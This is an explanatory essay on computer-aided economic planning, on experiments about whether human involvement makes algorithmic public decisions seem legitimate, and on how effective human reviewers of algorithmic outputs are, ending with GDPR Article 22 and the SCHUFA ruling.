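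The method does a little more than "adding up", because it also shares out stocks that fall short of the targets. Its rule for doing so contains a value judgement. The score depends only on the percentage shortfall, so a 10% shortage of insulin counts the same as a 10% shortage of ribbon. Planners could correct this by giving insulin a higher weight, but then they would need weights again.

### Billions of variables in half an hour

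Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that linear programmes ran about 180 times faster in 2020 than in 2001. Hardware contributed a factor of about 20 and better algorithms a factor of about nine. Even if all of that gain had come after Shalizi wrote, it would have reduced his thousand years only to five or six.

The larger change came from software that spreads the work over many graphics processors. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a problem with 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's 12 billion, in 1,905 seconds on 76 processors. They also solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes, which had taken 21 hours in an earlier study using conventional processors.

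Shalizi's formula was a worst-case guarantee, and real problems are often much easier. Stephen Wright (2025) explains the 3.5th power in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*. The method he describes may need a number of rounds proportional to the square root of *n*, and each round solves a system of equations, which takes up to *n*³ operations. In practice, the number of rounds grows very slowly. The software that Deza and colleagues built avoids solving those equations and instead uses multiplications that can be split among many processors. The theoretical guarantee has also improved to roughly the 2.37th power, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about five months.

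The record problem, which a computer solved in half an hour, is an invented one in which 34 goods move from factories through warehouses to five stores, not a plan for an economy. It has about two million constraints, whereas a national plan would need one for every product in every place, to keep use within supply. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A benchmark problem about locating heat sources, with only 32 million variables, remained unsolved, and an easier version of the same size took eight hours. Still, the number of variables is no longer a good reason to think the calculation impossible.

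### Voting on summaries

Shalizi's political argument does not depend on the speed of computers. Before the software can start, someone must give each product in each place a weight that represents how much it is worth. One person setting a weight every second would need 380 years to set 12 billion of them. Thirty million people could each set 400 and finish in under seven minutes, but each weight would then be one person's opinion about a product in someone else's town. Surveys like the one in Winston-Salem can find weights for three or four aims, but not for billions of items.

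Citizens or their representatives would therefore have to vote on summaries. Suppose the workshop's plan goes to a vote as "80 items, using all 80 hours". That summary fits 40 towels and 40 nappies, 20 towels and 60 nappies, or 80 nappies and no towels. Voters who approve it have approved all three, and planners then make a choice that matters a great deal to parents of babies. Shalizi objects that filling in the details takes the same kind of value judgement as the vote itself, so the planners' task is not merely technical. He is less concerned that voters do not see the whole plan, since nobody who makes a complicated decision sees all its consequences.

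A defender of planning could reply that parliaments already work this way when they approve money for schools and leave officials to choose the desks. If officials choose badly, a parliament can add a condition, such as enough nappies for every baby, and the planning software can treat it as a constraint. This works for the few items that become controversial. But a school that dislikes its desks can often buy others, while a plan for the whole economy leaves no other supplier. Citizens would depend on officials' judgement for nearly everything and discover most of the choices only when the goods arrived.

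Even a plan that everyone approved could disappoint, because people misjudge what they will want. Shalizi thinks any economy needs a constant flow of information from users to producers, and he knows of nothing that provides it as well as markets do. But he does not regard markets as neutral, because counting people's wants in proportion to their money is also a choice of weights, and it favours the rich.

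He still accepts that Kantorovich's method works when planners have good data, an unambiguous objective and a problem of limited scope, and that the limit on scope rises as computers improve. In *Planned Economies* (2021), a note he last revised in 2025, he calls planning within an economy essential. Firms plan in order to make a profit, and governments have to plan roads, dams and schools. A bus timetable is a problem of fairly limited scope, but Boston's experience shows that people can still dispute its objective.

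### Albert and Hahnel's councils

Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel avoid the need for one great vote. Albert and Hahnel, in *Looking Forward*, describe an economy in which people plan through councils at work and in their neighbourhoods. Each member has an equal vote. People earn according to their effort and sacrifice, with some allowance for need. Szczepanczyk (2023), in *Pseudocode and Algorithms for Computer Simulations of Democratically Planned Economies*, sets out the yearly procedure:

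1. A facilitation board announces a provisional price for every good, type of labour and natural resource.
2. Consumer councils propose what they want to consume. Worker councils propose what they will produce and what they need for it.
3. The board adds up the proposals, raises the price of whatever is short and lowers the price of whatever is in surplus.
4. The councils revise their proposals at the new prices, and the cycle repeats until supply roughly matches demand.

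A hypothetical bicycle market shows how the rounds converge. In each round, the board raises the price by a quarter of the percentage shortage, and it stops when the shortage is below 5%.

| Round | Price | Bicycles requested | Bicycles offered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 105.00 | 1,150 | 1,050 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 107.50 | 1,125 | 1,075 | 4.7% |

Consumers ask for fewer bicycles as the price rises because each council must keep within its members' income. Nobody has to read the whole plan, since each council approves its own part and learns about everyone else's wishes through the prices. The weights come from what people ask for, and they are less skewed towards the rich than market prices because incomes are more equal. But the plan is still 50 bicycles short, so somebody will have to decide who goes without.

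Such planning could be a market under another name. When a critic proposed an economy in which people exchange tokens for goods, Shalizi could not see how it differed from a market. He also thought that any decentralised plans would need coordination, either by a central authority or by mutual adjustment with many features of a market. Albert and Hahnel's scheme resembles Lange's board, but people state their demands before production begins, and income does not depend on ownership or bargaining power.

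### How many rounds would it take?

Critics have worried that the councils would never finish. *Computer Simulations of Participatory Planning* reports tests with 30,000 worker councils and 30,000 consumer councils, enough for a country of about 30 million people. When everything started at the same arbitrary price, the simulated councils needed an average of 11.85 rounds to bring every shortage and surplus within 5%, and 19.2 rounds to reach 3%. In a more realistic test, they started from the previous year's prices after small changes in technology and tastes, and needed five to eight rounds, with an average of 6.6. Szczepanczyk reports a similar average, 6.25, when a fifth of worker councils had increasing returns, which often cause trouble for planning methods.

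These results resolve the narrow worry about the number of rounds, but are much less informative about how long a round would take. Each simulated council is a formula that finds its best proposal at once, whereas a real neighbourhood council of 1,000 people would have to agree on one. If a round took a two-hour meeting, seven rounds would take 14 hours a year, or 28 for someone who also attends a council at work. Many people might accept that, but if everyone spoke at a neighbourhood meeting, each would have about seven seconds.

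The simulations also divide the economy into only 600 categories, including types of labour and natural resources, whereas Nove counted 12 million products. If real plans used categories as broad as "clothing", someone other than the council would have to choose the types and sizes, and the problem with summaries would return. If plans used detailed categories, families would have to predict their shopping a year ahead.

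Dishonesty is harder to simulate. Shalizi pointed out that people lie to planners about what they can produce and that mathematics offers no good remedy. In the simulations, about 100 worker councils make each product, so one that understated its capacity could hardly affect the price, though all 100 acting together could. In the model, pay also depends on how hard colleagues rate one another as working, but the simulations gave every consumer council the same income, so they did not test whether those ratings would be honest.

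The facilitation board might also have more influence than the procedure suggests. Participatory Economics' *Participatory Planning*, a page by the model's promoters, describes staff who follow agreed rules, have no discretion and could in theory be replaced by an algorithm. But Albert and Hahnel admit that prices may not settle neatly, because bringing one good closer to balance can unbalance another, and they call for flexible rules and experienced boards to guide the process. They also describe councils revising freely in the first two rounds and facing limits on changes from the third. People who can decide how far a council may change its proposal have some power over the plan, and they would need to answer to the councils for how they used it.

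### What faster computers leave to people

More computing power removes, or at least greatly reduces, the first of Shalizi's obstacles. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, notes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be the issue. It concedes that another objection still stands, that a planner would not know what to produce.

Fernández Salguero's simulation shows how easily a computed comparison can hide this second problem. A planner, an ordinary market and a more sophisticated market ran the same 15 invented economies, and the planner did best in every one. Its average loss, a score combining eleven kinds of harm from unmet essential needs to environmental damage, was about 0.10, against 0.27 to 0.31 for the markets. But the planner knew which inputs each product needed, while the simulated firms did not use that information,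 and in one typical economy about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. The score also assumed that the planner violated no rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that the experiment does not show planning to be superior.

Faster software could make approval better informed. An assembly could ask for more nappies and see the same afternoon how many fewer towels could be made, much as San Francisco's officials did with school hours. It could also reject a plan without waiting years for another. The members would still have to decide whose needs count for more, and they would depend on factories to report their capacity truthfully. They could examine only a tiny share of the details, so they would need a reason to trust the people who filled in the rest.

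## Do people see a decision as more legitimate when a person takes part?

People who cannot check a plan produced by an algorithm may still accept it if an official has reviewed it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives this idea some support. With some exceptions, it bars organisations from fully automating decisions about people, and it lists human intervention among the safeguards for people affected by automated decisions. That safeguard can protect people who do not know it exists. Researchers have instead studied whether human involvement makes decisions seem more legitimate, mostly using hypothetical cases.

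### Stories, forced choices and scales

Most of the evidence comes from *vignettes*, short descriptions of a decision that people read and then rate. Suppose 200 people read about the bus plan with stops at A, B and D. Half, picked at random, also read that a transport officer reviewed the plan. If this half gives the plan an average fairness rating of 5.0 out of 7 and the other half gives it 4.6, the sentence about the officer probably caused the difference, because the two groups were otherwise alike. The experiment cannot show how parents would react to a real officer after their child lost a stop.

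In a *factorial* vignette study, researchers vary several details at once and each person rates many stories. This lets researchers compare, for example, the effect of involving an officer with the effect of making fewer mistakes.

A *conjoint* experiment shows people two systems, each with a random mix of features, and makes them pick one. If people pick systems with an officer in 540 of 1,000 appearances and systems without one in 460 of 1,000, including an officer raises the chance of being picked by 8 percentage points. The method is good at measuring how much one feature matters relative to another. But people have to pick a system even if they find both unacceptable, so a feature's popularity does not prove that anyone would accept a system that has it.

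Survey *scales* combine the answers to several related questions. This reduces the effect of noise in any single answer and lets researchers measure separately, for example, whether people felt they had a say and whether they thought the process was fair.

### Politicians, computers and citizens' councils

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, measured input, throughput and output legitimacy with scales taken mostly from an earlier experiment by two of them. In that experiment, run in April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about the EU's annual budget. Everyone saw the same division of money between policy areas, but some read that politicians had decided it, some that an AI system had, and some that an AI system had proposed it and politicians had passed it.

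On scales from 1 to 5, respondents rated the AI system acting alone lower than the politicians on every measure. The gap was 0.49 for whether citizens had a say, 0.35 for both the quality of the process and acceptance of the decision, and 0.22 for whether the EU would reach its goals. When politicians passed the AI system's proposal, only the gap in whether citizens had a say remained significant, at 0.26. Even the politicians acting alone averaged only 1.90 for giving citizens a say.

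In the newer study, 1,205 people in Germany, matched to the population in age, gender and education, read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance of wind power. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated the council version 0.23 points higher for giving citizens a say, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any other measure. Half of the respondents also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, which might have made them more willing to accept unusual methods, but the warning made no significant difference.

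Lünich and colleagues point out that these two versions differ in more than the use of AI, because only one has a council. An ordinary planning office might have scored no better than the AI system. The council averaged only about 3.0, the middle of the scale, on statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process". Most residents never sit on such a council, and they may not feel that the few who do are acting for them.

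### When the machine does most of the work

In both experiments, politicians or officials had the last word, but respondents did not learn how closely they examined the AI system's proposals. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied exactly that. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about three decisions: where to send police patrols, whom a school should admit and where to settle refugees. All three worked in the same way for any one person, and there were four ways:

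- **Official alone:** an official, or a board in the school's case, analysed the case and decided.
- **Algorithm plus full analysis:** an algorithm made a prediction, and the official always analysed the case as well before deciding.
- **Mostly algorithm:** the official usually relied on the algorithm's prediction and analysed only some cases.
- **Algorithm alone:** the algorithm decided, and no official could override it.

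Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| | Official alone | Algorithm plus full analysis | Mostly algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrols | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People rated the combination of a prediction and a full human analysis highest and the algorithm alone lowest. The differences are modest. The largest overall gap, 0.56 points, is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, so even the algorithm alone seemed more fair than unfair.

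Overall, an official who usually followed the algorithm was rated about as highly as one who did all the work, 4.84 against 4.89. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are open to a moderate amount of delegation. But the results varied by type of decision. In school admissions, relying mostly on the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.29, a significant drop. In policing it raised the rating by 0.23, though that could be due to chance. People seemed indifferent only in refugee placement. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide for a school district considering delegating admissions.

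The police results are also odd because an officer acting alone did no better than an algorithm acting alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced people's trust in police officers.

### Potholes, parole and parking permits

*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) asked 294 Americans to rate decisions by a computer program and 305 to rate the same kinds of decision by groups of people. Each person read 30 stories and used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The stories varied the type of decision, the source of the data and the share of mistakes, from 10% to 50%. In the stories about programs, the organisation also either hired a professional to oversee the decision, told citizens that a program made it, or did neither.

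Programs with a hired overseer had an average legitimacy rating of +9, compared with −4 for programs with a notice and −26 for programs with neither. Decisions by groups of people averaged −9. An overseer made more difference when the stakes were higher. Compared with a notice, an overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding. For choosing which potholes to mend, the gain was 2 points, which could be chance. Waldman and Martin had expected an overseer to reassure people less as decisions became more important.

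Other findings suggest that people do not want a human for every task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees thought humans were fairer at complex tasks and algorithms were fairer at simple ones. They also cite a study by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged algorithms fairer than humans when a decision had severe consequences.

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. An administrator processed the application in every system, but the algorithm made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision.

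For visas, people were more likely to choose a system with a 75% human share than one with no human share. The same was true of parking permits that the council issued by location, with little discretion. When permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred to limit the human share to 25%. This may be surprising, since judging need seems to require a person. Perhaps people feared that local officials would use their discretion to favour some applicants, but the experiment did not test the reason.

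People seem to compare an algorithm with the particular official they expect to meet, and some expect to do badly with that official. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a traffic study by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the town's police force had too few Black officers.

Visible benefits can also outweigh a preference for humans. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments with 841 people on investing and dating. In one, 211 people in the United Kingdom imagined choosing between an algorithm and a human expert to invest part of their income. Each offered an estimated return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave advice or made the decision for the client. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely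 the algorithm), which was not significantly different from neutral. Across the experiments, people cared about the benefits and about keeping the final say. Schaap and colleagues argue that some earlier experiments favoured the human by giving people unequal information about how expert or accurate the two were.

In these experiments, the client had the final say, which people affected by public decisions rarely have. A family with a bad school timetable has no more control over it when an official approves it than when a program does.

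### Why people want a person there

The simplest explanation is that people expect fewer mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants to rate each procedure's accuracy. The algorithm plus full analysis scored 5.2 out of 7, the official alone 4.90 and the algorithm alone 4.83. The combination's higher expected accuracy explained a considerable part of its lead in fairness over the official alone. But participants rated the algorithm alone less fair than the official alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate, so expected accuracy does not explain why people dislike having no human at all.

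Hermstrüwer and Langenbach discuss dignity as one possible reason, since people may feel that a program treats them as a data point. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, looked instead at what people think of whoever decides. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers and could face a city's checks for illegal rentals. They also showed 223 people a scenario in which either software alone or software and an official together detect illegal rentals for a city.

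Participants rated the version with the official higher for ability (competence) and benevolence (concern for the people affected), and may also have rated it higher for integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). The official's involvement seemed to affect perceived fairness through participants' views of ability and integrity. Agreement with the city's rental policy may also have affected how fair participants found the process, by influencing how they saw the decision-maker's integrity. If so, their opinions of the software partly reflect their opinions of the rule it enforces.

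In other studies that Yurrita and colleagues review, people preferred humans because a human seemed easier to persuade and could consider things that numbers leave out. These motives can conflict with fairness to others. An official who listens may learn about a child's feeding tube, but an official who is easy to persuade may treat quieter applicants worse.

Human supervision alone may not be enough to make people see a decision as more legitimate. Yurrita and colleagues note two earlier experiments in which a person checked either every algorithmic decision or only those the system was unsure about. Participants in neither experiment rated the process as significantly fairer than full automation.

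### Reasons, accuracy and a welcome result

Telling people that a program is being used can matter as much to legitimacy as involving a person. In Waldman and Martin's stories, a program scored 23 points higher when the organisation told citizens about it than when it offered neither notice nor oversight. Replacing the notice with a human overseer added another 11 points. The first comparison may exaggerate the value of a notice, because participants who read the stories with neither were told outright that the organisation did not inform citizens, which makes it sound secretive. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of companies, found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

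In the British experiment, cost and accuracy influenced people's choices more than the human share did. People also preferred systems that offered a right of appeal, provided information about how the algorithm worked and did not share personal data. For visas, they preferred systems that a private company had not developed. Horvath and colleagues found little evidence for their hypothesis that a larger human share would make people more forgiving of inaccurate, costly or opaque systems. The human share mattered even less when they asked people to rate fairness instead of choosing a system. A 75% share raised the ratings slightly for visas and made no significant difference for parking.

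*Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes experiments on child protection services with 842 top-level Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Transparency about the algorithm and human discretion over the decision each raised perceived legitimacy, and both had larger effects on the administrators than on the citizens. Administrators who judge by their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much these safeguards will reassure the public.

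People's opinion of the result may matter more than whether a person takes part. In the wind turbine study, each extra point of support for wind power, on a five-point scale, was associated with ratings 0.48 points higher for the process and 0.88 points higher for acceptance of the decision. Replacing the AI system with a citizens' council did not significantly change either rating. These correlations do not prove that support for wind power caused the higher ratings, but they suggest that many people judged the procedure partly by what it was for.

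Researchers who study courts and police have long argued about how much a fair procedure matters compared with the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are willing to accept decisions that go against them if they think the procedure was fair. Waldman and Martin note later studies in which people who disagreed with a court's ruling thought the court less legitimate. The experiments on algorithms can hardly settle the argument, because in most of them nobody wins or loses. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, for example, rated each procedure without learning how any case turned out. The Swiss budgeting studies did cover unwelcome results, and in them a fair process could not fully make up for such results.

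### How far the evidence reaches

Almost all participants in these studies judged decisions that would never affect them. For example, British citizens judged decisions about work visas, which they do not need in Britain. The landlords whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed are a rare exception, but there were only 21 of them. Waldman and Martin's respondents also judged quickly, rating 30 stories in about ten minutes, or about 20 seconds each.

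Hermstrüwer and Langenbach reply that experiments in which people compare several features have predicted real behaviour remarkably well. This supports conjoint designs like that of Horvath and colleagues more than Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own design, in which each participant saw only one of the four procedures. People who see a single procedure may find it acceptable because they have nothing to compare it with.

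The samples are narrow too. Most of the experiments described here used American, British, German or Finnish respondents. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample, 63% were men and nearly four in five had at least a four-year degree. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28% covered the United States, more than the next two countries, Germany and the United Kingdom, combined. Only 21 concerned public administration. The review also found that trust in institutions can substitute for trust in the AI systems those institutions use. If so, an official's involvement may reassure people in countries where they trust officials, but have little effect or do harm where they don't.

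Several of the results are also old. The EU budget, British permit and wind turbine experiments, and Waldman and Martin's, took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Far fewer people had used a capable AI system at the time of these experiments. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach call findings like theirs snapshots and accept that opinions may change fairly quickly.

Survey answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In a German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions. In their own study, however, respondents accepted an AI-supported plan for wind turbines about as readily as one from a citizens' council. They suggest that people object to the general idea but judge a concrete case more pragmatically.

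### An overseer who changes nothing

Waldman and Martin's overseer has no stated powers and no record of success. The researchers varied the share of mistakes independently, so a story with an overseer was as likely to report 40% wrong decisions as a story without one. Each extra 10 percentage points of mistakes lowered a program's perceived legitimacy by about 11 points on average, and hiring an overseer instead of only giving notice raised it by about 11 points. An agency could therefore raise its score about as much by hiring one person as by cutting its wrong decisions from 40% to 30%, which added 10 points. If it had previously offered neither notice nor oversight, hiring the overseer would add 34 points, nearly as much as the 37 points from cutting wrong decisions from 40% to 10%.

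Readers could reasonably have assumed that the overseer would correct mistakes. The higher rating is deserved if he does. But if he approves whatever the program produces, just as many prisoners stay in jail by mistake, and the public is more content with the system. An agency that wants acceptance and is short of money has a reason to hire an overseer and leave the program unchanged. It could describe this arrangement without lying. In some of the systems in the British experiment, an administrator processed the application while the algorithm made 100% of the decision.

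In the American ratings of police, schools and refugee placement, participants rated an official who analysed every case 0.36 points higher than one who usually followed the algorithm. This suggests that the public would judge the two procedures differently if it knew which one was used. Outside an experiment, nobody tells applicants this, and a letter saying that an officer was involved in the decision would be true of both procedures. An agency could publish how often its officials did their own analysis and how often they overruled the algorithm, so that applicants would know which procedure they were more likely to get.

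## Does the person who reviews an algorithm's output really decide?

An officer's review can take an hour or ten seconds. In a hypothetical welfare office, software flags 200 claims a week as possible fraud, and one officer looks at each flag before the office stops any payments. Forty of the flags are mistakes, but she does not know which.

### What a reviewer needs

In a 35-hour week, the officer has about ten minutes for each claim, which is long enough to check a date but not to phone a claimant and wait for a bank statement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 book, calls approval of every case the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

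The officer also needs information the software lacks. A deposit that looks like undeclared wages may be an insurance payout, and the claimant is probably the only person who can tell her. If she sees only the records the software processed, she can do little more than repeat its calculation.

To really decide, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software's flag, and disagreeing must not be harder or riskier for her than agreeing. Suppose she can confirm a flag with one click but must write a justification to release a flagged claim. If she releases a false claim, her manager will ask why, but nobody will blame her for following the software. The economist Albright found signs of this kind of incentive in bail decisions, using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal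 cases. Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a release goes wrong.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the result, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who is exhausted or mainly wants to clear the backlog could have the power to change results and still approve everything.

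Even an ideal reviewer can correct only the cases she sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about public services in general. The welfare officer never sees the claims that the software passed. If the software instead chose which families to offer help, she would never see the families it wrongly overlooked.

Her overrides also have to be better than guesses. Suppose she releases 20 of the 40 mistaken flags and 20 of the 160 correct ones. She is four times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct flag, yet the office still handles 160 of the 200 claims correctly, the same number as the software alone. If the software were right 90% of the time, she would have to be nine times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct flag just to match it. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If stopping an honest family's money is twice as bad as paying a false claim,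 she needs only half those ratios to do as well as the software.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress the discretion of officials, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which they cannot reliably do.

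An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving officials real discretion does not solve the problem, because people are poor at judging when to use it. They often defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges depart from risk scores more freely, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

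Policies that demand meaningful involvement generally expect reviewers to understand the system and weigh its output against other factors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. A risk score can also shift reviewers' attention, so that they unknowingly give risk more weight than they otherwise would. The underlying problem, which the welfare sum illustrates, is that agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

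Green also objects that a reviewer makes a doubtful system easier to defend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if scores may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they may change one, the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness remain.

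The reviewer can then take the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective may have deserved some of the blame, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks leaders would have a motive to shift responsibility to reviewers even if they were good at their job.

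### What reviewers do in practice

The strongest recent support for Green's pessimism comes from a study of bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

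Accuracy here concerns the outcome that the algorithm predicts, but a judge may care about other things too. In Virginia, researchers found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. This makes sentences match the risk of reoffending less closely, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment. An agency that counts every such departure from the risk score as a mistake is treating prediction as the only aim.

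*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models were about equally accurate but were trained on decisions from slightly different years, and they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. If the officers relied on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

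The difference was only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The researchers conclude that the data rule out an effect larger than about one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one extra point would still raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter.

Conditions at the university favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced and had recommendation letters that the models lacked. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. But the experiment does not test whether the officers chose well, and it cannot show whether they ignored the scores or used them and sensibly discounted small differences.

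*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines what people add to an algorithm, using records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University. In the trial, 520 of 1,037 students received intensive advising from specially trained advisers who also had software warnings about struggling students. After four years, these students' grades averaged 0.16 points higher than the other students', and after six years more of them had graduated. These gains came from the whole programme, so they do not show how much the advisers' own judgement contributed.

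To study that judgement, the researchers paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's data and randomly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within each pair. If the actions had no effect and reflected nothing beyond the data, swapping them should not have weakened their link with later grades or enrolment. Swapping them did weaken the link for five of the 20 types of action, which made up 67% of everything the advisers did. The researchers call that share potentially "expertly targeted".

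The advisers' notes make this plausible. In one example, which the researchers based on a real case, an adviser found classes in nearby rooms for a student whose medical condition prevented walking long distances. But the 67% counts every action of a type that passed the test, including routine ones. Three of the five types were associated with worse results, and it is unclear from the statistics alone whether the actions did harm or advisers had spotted students in trouble. Georgia State was also the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant gains.

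The best evidence that reviewers can improve a public decision comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Workers there roughly halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they were less likely to follow a score when the software had displayed the wrong one, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. The smaller racial gap does not prove that children were safer, but the workers did notice wrong scores, which Green doubts reviewers can do. Green contrasts the 2020 study with others in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

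The hotline workers and college advisers knew things about each person that were missing from the data, which may explain why they did better than the police officers in London. Their performance could still change with time, because a reviewer may come to trust a tool too much or tire of its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool.

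### Testing the oversight first

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since he considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, wrong however accurate the software is. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

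| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would test how well people and the software work together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The welfare office could give its officers old claims whose true outcome it knows and count how many mistaken and correct flags they overturn. The agency would publish its findings, and an elected body or the public would have to approve them before the system went into use. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires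 city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Once the system was in use, the agency would keep recording overrides and check them for racial disparities.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green generalises from badly designed review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* recommends asking whether its four conditions hold in a particular setting, and predicts that oversight will be useful in many settings. The two sides disagree more about the starting assumption than about the method. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having reviewers make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, but he would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows that it works.

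Green's rule also makes it harder to introduce an algorithm than to keep an existing practice that may be worse. Nobody had to prove that bail judges were accurate before letting them detain people. Green says that rejecting an algorithm need not mean leaving things as they are, but people will usually live with the old system while an agency runs its tests. Public approval can also mean as little as a reviewer's signature. Boston's school committee approved a policy without seeing the school hours it would produce. Approval would mean more if the council saw the results of the officers' test, including how many honest claimants' payments the officers would have stopped.

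### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies are more likely to rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must include suitable safeguards.

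The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR with a nominal reviewer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score, though courts will have to decide how much reliance is enough for Article 22 to apply.

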